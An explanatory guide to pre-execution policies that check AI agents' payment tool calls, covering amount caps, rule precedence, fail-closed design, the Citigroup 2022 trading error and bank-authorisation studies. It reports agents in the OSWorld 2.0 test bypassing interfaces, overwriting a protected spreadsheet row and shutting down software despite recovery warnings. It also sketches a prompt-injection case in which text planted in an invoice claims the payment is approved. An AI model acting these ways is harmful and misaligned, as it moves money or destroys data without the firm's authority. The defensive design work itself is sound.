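# Pre-execution policies for AI agents: amount caps, rate limits and consent checks

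## What does a pre-execution policy decide, and how does a human question become a rule?

A pre-execution policy is a set of written rules that software applies to an AI agent's proposed action before the action takes effect. The software allows the action, denies it, or refers it to a named person, holding it until that person approves or rejects it. Firms use these policies to limit how much an agent can pay out, how often, at what price and with whose agreement. Most of the examples come from payments and trading because these controls are oldest there.

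An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and other software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to affect anything it has to issue a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes as a structured request to execute a named function with specific parameters. A tool call for a payment might name a function such as `send_payment` and give an amount, a currency and a payee. A pre-execution policy applies after the program around the model receives this request and before the function runs. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a program for running agents, states that the model may propose an action, but the surrounding program determines whether it runs and under what constraints.

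### Actions that read and actions that change something

Most pre-execution rules apply to mutating actions, which change something outside the agent. Examples are sending a payment, cancelling a customer's booking and buying currency. Looking up an account balance, reading a booking and fetching an exchange rate are also tool calls, but they only retrieve information. Accidentally repeating a balance lookup has little effect, while repeating a payment moves the money twice.

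The software needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which agents connect to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or as safe to call again with the same arguments. The standard's defaults treat an unlabelled tool as one that modifies things, possibly destructively, and is unsafe to repeat. These defaults are sensible, but the labels are only hints. A supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and the project's maintainers advise developers to rely on deterministic controls for actual safety guarantees. A firm that relies on a payment policy therefore needs its own list of the tools that move money.

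Checking only mutating actions misses some policy violations. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) studied the written policies in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which agents have both read-only and mutating tools. In the telecom tasks, 54.0% of the policy requirements concerned the order of steps, compared with 4.7% in the airline tasks and 3.6% in the retail tasks. A telecom agent can skip a diagnostic step and give the customer the wrong instruction without proposing a mutating call, so a check on such calls would never run. Checking only mutating calls works better for payments, because the harm happens at an identifiable call.

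### The decision

The decision can be written as a function:

*f*(action, permissions, facts, rules) → allow, deny or refer

The action is the tool call with its arguments. The permissions describe what the agent may do, such as whether it may pay suppliers or only read invoices. The facts are stored information that the tool call doesn't contain, such as how much the firm has already paid the supplier. The rules determine the outcome from the other inputs.

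The idea is older than AI agents. In Special Publication 800-162 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues define a form of access control in which the system checks attributes of the person, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. An employee who opens the payments system usually intends to use it, but an agent may be acting on an instruction it found in an email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore adds the origin of the instruction to the inputs, so that the policy can consider whether it came from the person the agent works for or from material the agent retrieved. The book also applies the check to the action, so an agent with lawful access to the data can still be blocked from placing an order or moving funds.

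Other designs use nearly the same function with different inputs and labels. Jin and colleagues' function takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy, and returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". Uchibeke's specification, the Open Agent Passport, uses "escalate" instead of "prompt". The same label can also mean different things in different designs. In *POLAR* (2026), a safety check for agents' tool calls, "approve" lets the call run. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, "approve" means that someone else must still approve the call before it can run. AOS also has a "modify" outcome and can attach obligations to any outcome, so it can allow a call on a condition.

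Both Uchibeke and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* require the function to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outcome. A language model judging a payment can't guarantee this, since its answer can vary between runs and a clever message can change it. Under a deterministic function, the same payment can still get different answers at different times, because the total already sent is one of the inputs. A payment of 3,000 dollars may pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon because that total has grown.

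A policy that fails closed denies the action when an input is missing, for example because the ledger is offline, the tool call lacks a currency, or the policy file won't load. Uchibeke's version denies a call when the agent's credential is invalid, expired or suspended, when no policy is available, or when the call lacks a required field. The drawback of failing closed is that an outage in the policy service stops legitimate payments along with bad ones. Uchibeke lets operators switch to failing open during development or migration, and the audit log records the override.

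A check meant to fail closed, blocking a call when something goes wrong, can still let calls through. Claude Code, a coding agent, lets users attach their own scripts, called hooks, to run before a tool call. According to the hooks guide from Anthropic, its developer, a script that ends with exit code 2 blocks the call, while any other non-zero code lets the call proceed with an error notice. A script that crashes will commonly end with code 1. That is reasonable for a hook that tidies a file's formatting, but a payment cap built the same way would not be enforced when its script crashed. Jin and colleagues state that ambiguous cases fail closed in their design, yet their printed procedure ends by allowing any valid call that no rule matches, unless the tool itself requires confirmation. The policy service described in *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business,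 AWS, denies any call that no rule permits. The AWS default is safer for payments, because a forgotten rule then leads to a blocked payment and a supplier's complaint rather than a loss.

### An invoice in euros

In the example used from here on, a firm's agent is about to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,800 euros from a dollar account. The quoted exchange rate is 1.1110 dollars per euro. The reference rate, which comes from a source independent of the party making the quote, is 1.1000. The firm has already paid this supplier 5,000 dollars today. The manager approved the invoice 26 hours ago.

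The firm's policy allows up to 6,000 dollars in one payment, up to 10,000 dollars per supplier per day, and a spread of up to 50 basis points (0.5 per cent) between the quote and the reference rate. The manager's consent is valid for 24 hours.

### From the question to the rule

A clerk paying this invoice would check several things without putting them into words, such as whether the amount looks normal and whether the supplier's name already came up that morning. Software can make these checks only if someone writes them down, which happens in two stages. In *Proposed Model for Natural Language ABAC Authoring*, Turner (2017) reads Special Publication 800-162 as first prescribing policies in natural language and then implicitly calling for their automated translation into machine-executable code. Most of the difficulty lies in making the natural-language version exact enough to translate.

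A rule writer first states the implicit question, such as "Have we already paid them today?" Here, "today" could mean the calendar day or the previous 24 hours, and "paid" may or may not include payments still waiting to go out. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, resolves both ambiguities by using rolling totals and counting outstanding reservations as well as completed payments.

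The next step is to name the fact that would answer the question and identify a trustworthy source for it. The agent's own account is a poor source, because agents can misread documents and text planted in a document can mislead them. In Kang and colleagues' system, facts and eligibility count only when a tool result confirms them, while a user's choices and consent count from the user's own messages. The amount is a partial exception, because the policy can read from the tool call the sum that will leave the account if the call runs. The policy needs another source to check whether the supplier billed that sum.

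The next step is to set the threshold and the period it covers. Small errors here change what the rule does. In one AWS example, the requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. On a separate toolkit page, AWS turns an English sentence about transfers of "less than $10,000" into a test for amounts below 10,000, which matches the sentence. Neither rule tests the currency, so both assume that every amount is in dollars. Uchibeke's sample refund rule requires a currency field and denies any currency that isn't on a list.

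*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends that the ceiling be set and reviewed by people independent of the agent's development team, since developers have an interest in an agent that rarely stops.

The last choice is what happens when an action fails the test. The same finance text sends an action above the ceiling to a human approver instead of blocking it, because a large refund may be correct. Denial suits actions that nobody should be able to approve. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which sorts agents' tool calls into execute, ask and refuse, reserves refusal for acts such as tampering with an audit trail, whatever authority the agent claims. It sends a call to a person when the action could be reasonable but something is missing, such as a clear chain of authority. Denial can also help when the agent can fix the problem alone. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine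 for agents, returns each denial to the agent so that it can correct the call without involving the user.

Applying these steps to the invoice gives four rules. The firm sets the limits, and the outcomes in the last column are one sensible choice among several.

| Question at the screen | Fact that answers it | Where the value comes from | Limit and period | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
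| Is this too much? | Value of this payment in dollars | The tool call that will run, with a trusted rate for any conversion | 6,000 dollars per payment | Refer to a person with authority over larger sums |
| Have we already paid them today? | Dollars already sent to the supplier, plus this payment | The firm's payment ledger | 10,000 dollars per supplier per day | Refer to the same person |
| Is this rate fair? | Spread between the quote and the reference rate | A rate source independent of the party making the quote | 50 basis points at the time of the quote | Deny, so that the agent can seek another quote |
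| Did the manager agree? | What the manager approved, and when | A consent record that the agent cannot edit | 24 hours from approval | Refer to the manager for a fresh approval |

Once the table is complete, the code is short. Jin and colleagues give a rule four parts: a condition on the tool's name, a condition on its arguments, a condition on the current state, and an outcome. The rule applies when all three conditions hold. The first row becomes a rule that refers any `send_payment` call above 6,000 dollars, whatever the state. The second row needs a condition on state because the tool call doesn't include what the firm sent that morning. Some of what the clerk contributes, such as a sense that the supplier has been behaving oddly, can't be expressed in this form, whatever the threshold.

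### When several rules give different answers

Four rules apply to the invoice, and they may return different outcomes. The policy usually adopts the most restrictive outcome that any rule returns. Deny is the most restrictive, followed by refer and then allow, so a single denial blocks the payment even if every other rule allows it. A denial also overrides a referral, so a manager doesn't have to review a payment that would fail anyway.

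Anthropic's Claude Code combines its hooks' decisions this way, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow, where "defer" saves the call for another program to handle later. Every hook runs to the end before Claude Code merges the results, and Anthropic warns users not to rely on one hook's denial to prevent another's side effects. For example, if the daily-total check adds a payment to the total as it runs, and the exchange-rate check then denies the payment, the total includes money that was never sent. The software should update the total only once the combined decision is known.

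Some systems work differently. Suppose a firm caps refunds at $500 and later adds a rule for a holiday sale that allows refunds up to $2,000. An agent then proposes a $900 refund.

- If the most restrictive answer wins, the software denies the refund.
- In *AESP* the refund goes through. An action there must pass every check within one policy, but passing any one policy is enough, so the most permissive matching policy decides. *AESP* adopts this to let temporary and per-vendor policies coexist with a base policy. It places the responsibility for not issuing overly broad policies on the human owner, and it requires human authorisation for any change that widens an agent's permissions.
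- In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), which describes a layer of policies for general-purpose agents, the policy with the highest priority applies, so the answer depends on how the firm ranked the two.
- Under the procedure of Jin and colleagues the first matching rule in the host's list decides. They run a separate set of denial rules before that list, so that a broad permission cannot shadow them.

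In AWS's service, a rule that forbids an action overrides every rule that permits it, but if no rule forbids the action, one matching permission is enough to allow it. A firm that writes its 500-dollar cap as "permit refunds below 500", as AWS's own example does, therefore loses the cap if somebody adds a wider permission. To make the cap hold regardless of what permissions colleagues add later, the firm has to write it as a prohibition on refunds above the limit.

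When the most restrictive answer wins, adding a rule can never turn a denial into an allow. New rules are therefore safe to add, but creating an exception requires editing the rule that denies. AWS's policy language allows an "unless" clause inside a prohibition, which lists the cases the prohibition doesn't cover. Firms that leave out such clauses will see more false refusals (legitimate actions that the policy blocks) with each rule they add.

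## Why can nobody assume that a person will look at the action and notice a mistake?

When a clerk pays a supplier through a bank's website, the site usually shows a summary for the clerk to confirm before the money leaves. For the invoice of 4,800 euros, the summary would list the payee, the account number, the rate of 1.1110 and a charge of 5,332.80 dollars. The clerk can catch mistakes here that nobody told them to look for. They may notice that a charge of 533,280 dollars has two digits too many, that the payee's name is unfamiliar, or that the rate seems poor because they bought euros at 1.10 the day before. If the site also lists recent payments, the clerk may see that 5,000 dollars went to the same supplier today and wonder whether a colleague has already paid the bill.

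When a firm hands its payments to an agent, these checks disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

### Payments without a screen

An agent usually pays through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. When the agent calls `send_payment`, the payment provider's software returns a success message or an error. It may reject an account number in the wrong format, but it will accept 533,280 dollars instead of 5,332.80 if the account holds enough money and no limit applies. Nobody sees the amount before the money is sent, so a person could notice the mistake only by reading the log afterwards.

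An agent may bypass the bank's confirmation page even when it is given a browser and the bank's ordinary website. If it works through code or files instead, it misses any warning that appears only in the visible interface. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long office tasks, includes an analysis of 216 runs by two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks, and in about 14% they extracted information that the application held but did not display. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. In a purchase-order task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

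### Agents that read the screen

Other agents work through the screen by taking a screenshot, choosing an action, clicking or typing, and then taking another screenshot. The argument that these agents misread the screen is weak and getting weaker. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, an older test of short desktop jobs.

Longer jobs are harder. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the best agent tested in June 2026, also Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them. Its partial score was 54.8%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. The difference between the two kinds of score matters when comparing these results with later ones. If *s* is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on a task, from 0 to 1, and *N* is the number of tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the scores as follows:

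partial score = 100 × (sum of *s* over all tasks) / *N*

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks where *s* = 1) / *N*

An agent that earns 0.9 on every task has a partial score of 90 and a binary score of zero. *RSIAgent* also uses a later release of the test and only the 82 tasks that run offline. A higher score published since June may therefore reflect a better model, partial scoring or a different set of tasks. Newer models will probably get higher binary scores too, so the case for a payment policy shouldn't depend on those scores staying low.

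For payments, how the agents failed matters more than how often. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks, but rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. In one task, an agent filing an expenses claim read the rules on account codes, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the claim could still contain wrong fields or lack documents. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. In another task, an agent responded to an unexpected prompt by repeatedly shutting down the office software and ignoring warnings about recovering the document, so that it could carry on.

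An agent reads a confirmation page mainly to check whether the payment is ready to send and to find the button. If it has misread the invoice and entered 48,000 euros, the page will show 48,000 euros, as the agent expects. Even a perfect reading of the page won't reveal the error, because the page only repeats what the agent entered. To notice the error, the agent would need a separate idea of what the amount should be, like that of a clerk who has paid this supplier every month for two years.

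Better reading can even increase a different risk, prompt injection, because an agent with sharper vision also reads an attacker's planted text more accurately. For example, an attacker could write in the reference field of an invoice that the manager has already approved the payment and that the agent should confirm it. A clerk would probably find this strange, but a language model receives the text on the page and its user's instructions as parts of the same input, and it may treat the planted text as an instruction.

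An agent that ignored on-screen messages would be useless for much office work. In the purchase-order task of *OSWorld 2.0*, a chat message arrives while the agent is working and overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. The agent is supposed to act on both, and *OSWorld 2.0* treats missing them as a failure. But if an agent readily follows new messages, an attacker who can post one can exploit that. The agent needs to know who sent the message and whether that person may change the budget, and it can't determine either from the wording on the screen.

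The screen can also change between an agent's screenshot and its click. On a simulated travel site, a pop-up moved in that interval, so the agent clicked where the close button had been. If an exchange rate refreshed in the same interval, an agent could confirm a rate it never saw.

### The Citigroup trade of 2 May 2022

People can miss enormous errors even when they look at the screen. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm set out to sell a basket of European shares worth 58 million dollars. The sale was a hedge, intended to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of two British regulators that fined the firm, describes the error.

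The order form accepted either the basket's value in dollars or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. One unit was worth 7,684.40 dollars, so the software created 349 share orders with a total value of 444 billion dollars, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

The trader did check the size, but in only one field. That field normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used minus one as the price and the field displayed minus 58,000,000, which the trader read as the 58 million they expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

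At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible unless the trader scrolled. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the other regulator, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 were soft warnings, which a trader can dismiss. The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader clicked the first without scrolling down. A last window, titled "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed the value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

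The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

The figures from the FCA make it possible to separate what each control stopped:

| Control | What happened | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders above 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders | 248 billion dollars |
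| Soft warnings | The trader overrode all of them | None |
| Final confirmation | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Checks on arrival in the trading system | Rejected 7 orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 billion dollars |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Halted 242 orders that had begun to trade | 163 billion dollars |
| Cancellation by the trader | Ended the 42 orders that were still active | 24.6 billion dollars |

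The law firm Linklaters reports in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that automated systems blocked 95%. Some of that was luck, since seven of the orders failed only because data was missing or the holiday had closed the market.

The limit of 2 billion dollars per order stopped a large part of the basket but was still far too high. The 349 orders in the intended basket of 58 million dollars would have averaged about 166,000 dollars each, so the limit was some 12,000 times that average. The 291 orders that passed the hard blocks averaged about 670 million dollars each. A limit on single orders also does not restrict how many orders can pass together.

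The desk needed a hard block on the value of the whole basket to do that, but didn't have one. The firm's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled every order. A hard block that compared each order with the average daily trading in that share would also have cancelled them all, but the firm applied that block only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

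London had a soft warning for baskets above 100 million dollars, and this basket triggered it. The price feed was down, so the warning showed the words "Wave notional cannot be found" instead of a total. "Wave notional" is the firm's term for the value of the whole basket. According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the 711 lines to read this message. A control that fails closed would have refused a basket whose value it couldn't calculate. Within eleven days, the firm added a hard block on baskets above 4 billion dollars and cut the limit for a single order to 250 million.

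The desk's habits may help explain the trader's click. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that correctly described a problem with an order. The trader explained that traders often received this pop-up because of data and price-limit issues. Linklaters suggests that traders may have learned from the interface to click through pop-ups. The firm's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

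Other people could also have noticed the mistake. The trading system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for that team didn't escalate them. While prices fell, the covering desk's staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out what was moving the market. A separate monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

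This is one case, and it became public because it went badly. Regulators don't publish notices about traders who read a warning and cancel their orders, so the case is no basis for estimating how often people miss such errors. But it shows that the person who made an error of this size and two groups of colleagues can all miss it, even with the correct total on the screen.

### Bank customers and altered payment details

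Experiments with bank customers give some idea of how often people miss a changed payment. Many banks have sent customers a text message with the amount, the payee's account number and a code that the customer types into the website to approve the payment. This protects a customer whose computer is infected if they compare the account number in the message with the one they meant to pay.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this kind of protection. According to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*, participants made payments at a simulated online bank, and in the attacks the account number in the text message differed from the intended one. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when five or more digits differed and 61% of the time when only one did. In *Display Security for Online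 Transactions* (2010), Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang describe the larger change as half the digits and the smaller one as a single digit out of eight. They attribute the result to a basic limit on people's ability to compare long strings, and they expect longer international account numbers to make the problem worse.

Participants at a simulated bank may check less carefully than they would at home because none of their own money is at stake. A clerk with fifty invoices to pay isn't risking their own money either, and may also check less carefully.

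Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, used a harder attack. They asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices by transfer, using the same approval method they used with their own bank. For the second invoice, the researchers secretly replaced the payee's account number and showed the false number on the confirmation page too, so only the invoice had the right one. Many participants checked the payment against the screen instead of the invoice, so they compared one false number with another. A majority didn't check at all. People with a technical background, or with experience of several approval methods, were less likely to fall for the attack.

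*Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, Technical University of Berlin, 2017) found that 28% of participants used the code without checking the amount or the account number. Most of the same participants distrusted a fraudulent email. Being suspicious of emails evidently doesn't make people check a payment they believe they started themselves.

These rates shouldn't be averaged because they measure different things. AlZomai and colleagues measured how many attacks succeeded, while the Berlin figure is the share of people who didn't look. An attack can also succeed when a person looks but misses a single changed digit.

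European payment law now requires banks to tie each code to one payee and one amount, so that a thief can't use it to approve a different payment. In *How to Attack PSD2 Internet Banking* (2019), Haupert and Gabert call the rule an improvement but point out that it doesn't account for all technical and human weak points. A customer who types in the code without reading the message approves the payment even if the message names the wrong payee.

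Warnings have a mixed record too. *Digital payment transactions*, from heise online, reports a German consumer survey in which only 16% of scam victims recognised the scam after a warning message. Many took the warning as confirmation that they were acting correctly. The survey probably understates how useful warnings are, because someone who read one and stopped in time wouldn't count as a victim. Even so, warnings are a poor last defence when some people take them as reassurance.

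Comparing two account numbers is tedious for a person and easy for software. Alzomai and colleagues therefore proposed that the customer's phone photograph the payment details on the computer screen, convert the picture into text and compare that text with the bank's message. The conversion worked in 49 of 60 attempts by 12 people.

Their design wouldn't catch the attack by Haupert and Gabert if the phone photographed the altered confirmation page. The screen and the message would contain the same false number, so the phone would report a match. Software can compare numbers far more reliably than a person, but it needs a number from a source the attacker hasn't reached. For the euro invoice, that would be the account number the firm recorded for the supplier before the invoice arrived.

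### What a person knows that no rule lists

People do notice mistakes, as the Citigroup trader did. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate system showing the desk's overall exposure, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. According to the PRA, the trader expected the desk to be about 1.075 billion dollars "long", meaning it would gain if prices rose. Instead it was 800 million dollars "short", meaning it would lose if they rose, and the figure was growing fast, mostly in European shares. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10.

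By then the firm's software had suspended 242 orders, each for breaking a particular limit, but none of those suspensions had led anyone to realize that the whole basket was a mistake. The trader realized this within minutes because they knew what the client had ordered and roughly what the desk's position should be.

The experiments also contain evidence that people catch errors. When AlZomai and colleagues changed five or more digits, 79% of the attacks failed. A firm that removes the person loses whatever protection that person provided. Some of the errors people catch don't show up in the payment data. A clerk may know that the supplier delivered only half the order, or that the director who supposedly asked for an urgent transfer is on a long flight. The agent and the policy will both miss this unless someone has recorded it where the system can access it.

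Nobody can plan for someone to notice a mistake that way, though. The trader looked at the right screen eleven minutes after the pop-up appeared, while checking something else, and by then the firm had already sold shares it never meant to sell. A hard limit applies whether or not anyone is looking, and it keeps the damage small until someone does.

The limit also has to be high enough to allow the largest trade the desk might legitimately make, so it can miss mistakes smaller than that. The basket limit that Citigroup added in May 2022 would have stopped the 444 billion dollar order at once, but it would have allowed a basket of 3.9 billion dollars, 67 times the intended size. The trader could have recognised that basket as wrong by remembering that the hedge was supposed to be 58 million dollars.

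## Is this amount too large?

A per-action cap is the largest amount that an agent can move in one action. To apply it, the software reads the amount and currency from the tool call, converts the amount into the currency of the cap and compares the two. The comparison takes one line of code. Most mistakes happen in the conversion, which can be written as:

value in dollars = *a* ÷ 10^*d* × *r*

Here *a* is the number in the tool call and *r* is the price in dollars of one whole unit of the currency. The exponent *d* is 2 if the tool takes amounts in cents and 0 if it takes them in whole euros. For the invoice of 4,800 euros, a tool that takes cents receives 480000, so the value is 480000 ÷ 10² × 1.1110 = 5,332.80 dollars. This is below the cap of 6,000 dollars, so this rule allows the payment.

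The quoted rate of 1.1110 gives the sum that will leave the account. The reference rate of 1.1000 gives 5,280 dollars, which is also within the cap. If only one of the two results were within the cap, the firm should use the larger one, because a wrong quote could otherwise make a large payment look small.

Some policy services can't do this conversion. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can read the caller's identity and the tool's inputs, but not exchange rates, account balances or payment history. The firm could add an exchange rate to the tool's inputs, but then the agent would supply it. It is safer to set a separate cap for each currency, such as 5,400 for payments in euros, and have someone update the caps when rates move.

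Fireblocks' *Policy rule parameters*, a guide to software that controls companies' crypto wallets, describes both kinds of cap. A firm can limit a transfer to 5 bitcoins or to $5,000 worth of any asset. Fireblocks recommends the dollar cap because one rule then covers every asset. A bitcoin cap works without a price source, but the dollar value it allows rises and falls with the price of bitcoin.

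### Cents, yen and tokens

Payment providers often expect amounts in a currency's smallest unit. According to Stripe's *Supported currencies*, a charge of 10 dollars is written as 1000, while a charge of 10 yen is written as 10 because the yen has no smaller unit.

Suppose a firm attaches the AWS rule that permits refunds below 500 to a tool that takes amounts in cents. The rule blocks every refund of 5 dollars or more, and customers soon complain. If the rule's author instead writes the 6,000-dollar cap as 600000, thinking in cents, and the tool takes amounts in dollars, the agent can send up to 600,000 dollars. This mistake is harder to notice because ordinary payments still go through.

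The right *d* depends on the payment tool as well as the currency. Tazapay's *Decimal Currencies* tells developers to write 100 yen as 10000, which at Stripe would mean 10,000 yen. Stripe also has exceptions. The Icelandic króna no longer has a smaller unit, but Stripe still expects 500 for a charge of 5 krónur so that older software keeps working. A firm therefore needs a table of units for each tool, and the policy should deny payments in any currency missing from the table.

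Crypto tokens can have many more decimal places. Coinbase's *Update policy* explains that ether's smallest unit is the wei and that one ether is 10¹⁸ wei. Each of the other tokens it covers has its own number of decimals, which software can read from the token's contract, the program that runs the token. Coinbase's policy rules express limits on ether in wei and limits on dollar value in cents. A cap of one ether is therefore written as a 1 followed by 18 zeros, and a reviewer could easily miss an extra zero that raises the cap to ten ether.

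Coinbase ignores the dollar limit on test networks, where tokens have no value, so a firm cannot find such mistakes in the limit by trying its rules there.

A plain comparison also allows negative amounts, since they are all below 6,000. The policy should deny amounts of zero or less before comparing the rest with 6,000.

### Quantity and value

The Citigroup trader typed a value into the field for units, and Bithumb, a South Korean crypto exchange, made a similar error on 6 February 2026. Financial News (2026) reports that Bithumb had planned to give 249 winners of a promotion a total of 620,000 won (about 400 dollars). The Korea Times' *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (2026) reports that an employee entered bitcoin instead of won, and the exchange credited the winners with about 620,000 bitcoins. Bithumb later reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won (1.6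 million dollars).

A person made this mistake, but an agent filling in the same two fields could make it too. The number was 620,000 in both the intended and the actual payout, so a cap on the number alone would have allowed both or blocked both. A cap in won that converted bitcoins at the market price would have stopped the payout. A check against Bithumb's own holdings would also have stopped it. MEXC, another exchange, puts those holdings at about 42,800 bitcoins, and Bithumb credited its customers with more than fourteen times that amount.

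A cap on ether can also be mistaken for a cap on transfers of other tokens. Coinbase's rule for ether checks only the transaction's own value field. A transfer of another token usually leaves that field at zero, so the cap doesn't limit it.

### Several payments in one call

One tool call can contain many payments. As with the Citigroup basket, a limit on each item doesn't limit the total. With a cap of 6,000 dollars per invoice, a file of 40 invoices for 5,000 dollars each passes and pays out 200,000 dollars, unless a cap also applies to the whole call. An agent can also split the payments across separate calls, which only a running total across calls can catch.

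A call's amount is harder to calculate when money moves in both directions. Fordefi, which also makes software for companies' crypto wallets, calculates two totals, described in its *Rule Conditions and Actions*. The outgoing amount is everything that reduces the wallet's holdings, and the net amount is the outgoing amount minus what comes back. A swap of 100 dollars of one token for 99.99 dollars of another has an outgoing amount of 100 dollars and a net amount of one cent.

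The net amount is useful for swaps because it measures what the firm lost in the exchange, but it is a poor limit on size. When a firm borrows tokens, the debt cancels out the tokens it receives, so a rule allowing a net amount of up to $1,000 also allows a loan of $1,000,000. For a supplier's invoice, the firm should use the outgoing amount, since the goods it gets in return don't appear in the transaction.

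The net amount can also change without anyone editing the rule. If a firm deposits 500 dollars and receives a token with no known price, Fordefi values that token at zero, so the net amount is 500 dollars. Once the token gets a price, the net amount of the same deposit drops to about zero, and the rule may start allowing deposits of any size.

### Assets with no known price

A dollar cap can't work if the software doesn't know what the asset is worth. The policy should then fail closed, but whether it does can depend on the rule's wording.

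Suppose one firm writes "allow transfers up to 1,000 dollars" and denies everything else, while another writes "block transfers above 1,000 dollars" and allows everything else. The two policies give the same result as long as every asset has a price. If the price is missing and the software skips the rule, the first policy denies the transfer and the second allows it.

An earlier edition of Fordefi's *Rule Conditions and Actions* described software that skipped any rule with an amount limit if the asset had no dollar value, including rules meant to block large transfers. In the current version, a rule for amounts up to a limit doesn't apply when the amount is unknown, but a rule for amounts above a limit does. Both firms' rules now fail closed, but a rule with no amount limit still applies, so a broad "allow" further down the list can let the transfer through.

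Other products make the choice explicit. Seashail's *Policy And Approvals*, the guide to a crypto wallet for agents, includes a setting called `deny_unknown_usd_value`.

Failing closed when a price is missing gives people a reason to look for a workaround. When an automated transfer fails because an exchange rate is missing or out of date, Fireblocks' *Automation action failed USD denomination is not supported for an asset* suggests entering the amount in tokens instead, such as 1,000 USDC. That is reasonable for USDC, which is designed to stay worth one dollar, but for a little-known token, somebody would have to work out what 1,000 tokens are worth and check again whenever the market moved.

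### Fixed and relative caps

A fixed cap is easy to explain and needs little data, but at the quoted exchange rate the agent could overpay the invoice by 600 euros without exceeding the 6,000-dollar cap.

A rule can compare the payment with the invoice. It could require the two amounts to be equal, or allow any amount up to the unpaid part of the invoice, so that instalments and early-payment discounts still pass. The invoice amount has to come from the firm's accounts system, since an agent that misread the invoice would give the same wrong figure for both amounts. The comparison can't detect a forged invoice that someone has already entered into the accounts, and some payments, such as a goodwill payment to an unhappy customer, have no invoice.

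A cap can also depend on what the supplier usually receives. If the median of its past payments is 5,000 dollars, the firm might refer anything above three times that amount. Under the same rule, a 14,000-dollar payment to a caterer who normally gets 300 would exceed the cap. New suppliers have no history, so the firm should refer their first payments or apply a low fixed cap. A supplier that raises its bills slowly will also raise its own cap, because the median rises with them.

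Some firms may prefer to cap payments at a share of the account balance, such as 10 per cent. This prevents one mistake from emptying the account, and it would have stopped the Bithumb payout. But the limit isn't based on what the firm owes. A 10 per cent cap allows a payment of 200,000 dollars when the account holds 2 million, and blocks the euro invoice when it holds 40,000.

These caps work well together, with the lowest one setting the limit, but a service that reads only the call's inputs can apply only the fixed cap.

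### Choosing the limit

Past payments are a good starting point for a fixed cap. Suppose the firm lists last year's payments to suppliers and removes duplicates and known mistakes, because including them would make the cap look too low. Of the 1,000 correct payments left, 820 were for 3,000 dollars or less, 150 were between 3,000 and 6,000, 24 between 6,000 and 12,000, and 5 between 12,000 and 25,000. The remaining payment was an insurance premium of 30,000.

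| Cap in dollars | Correct payments above the cap | Share of all payments | Largest loss from one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 180 | 18% | 3,000 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 12,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 12,000 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 25,000 |

The second column shows the number of correct payments above the cap. These are false refusals if the policy denies them, but if it refers them, they wait for a person to review them.

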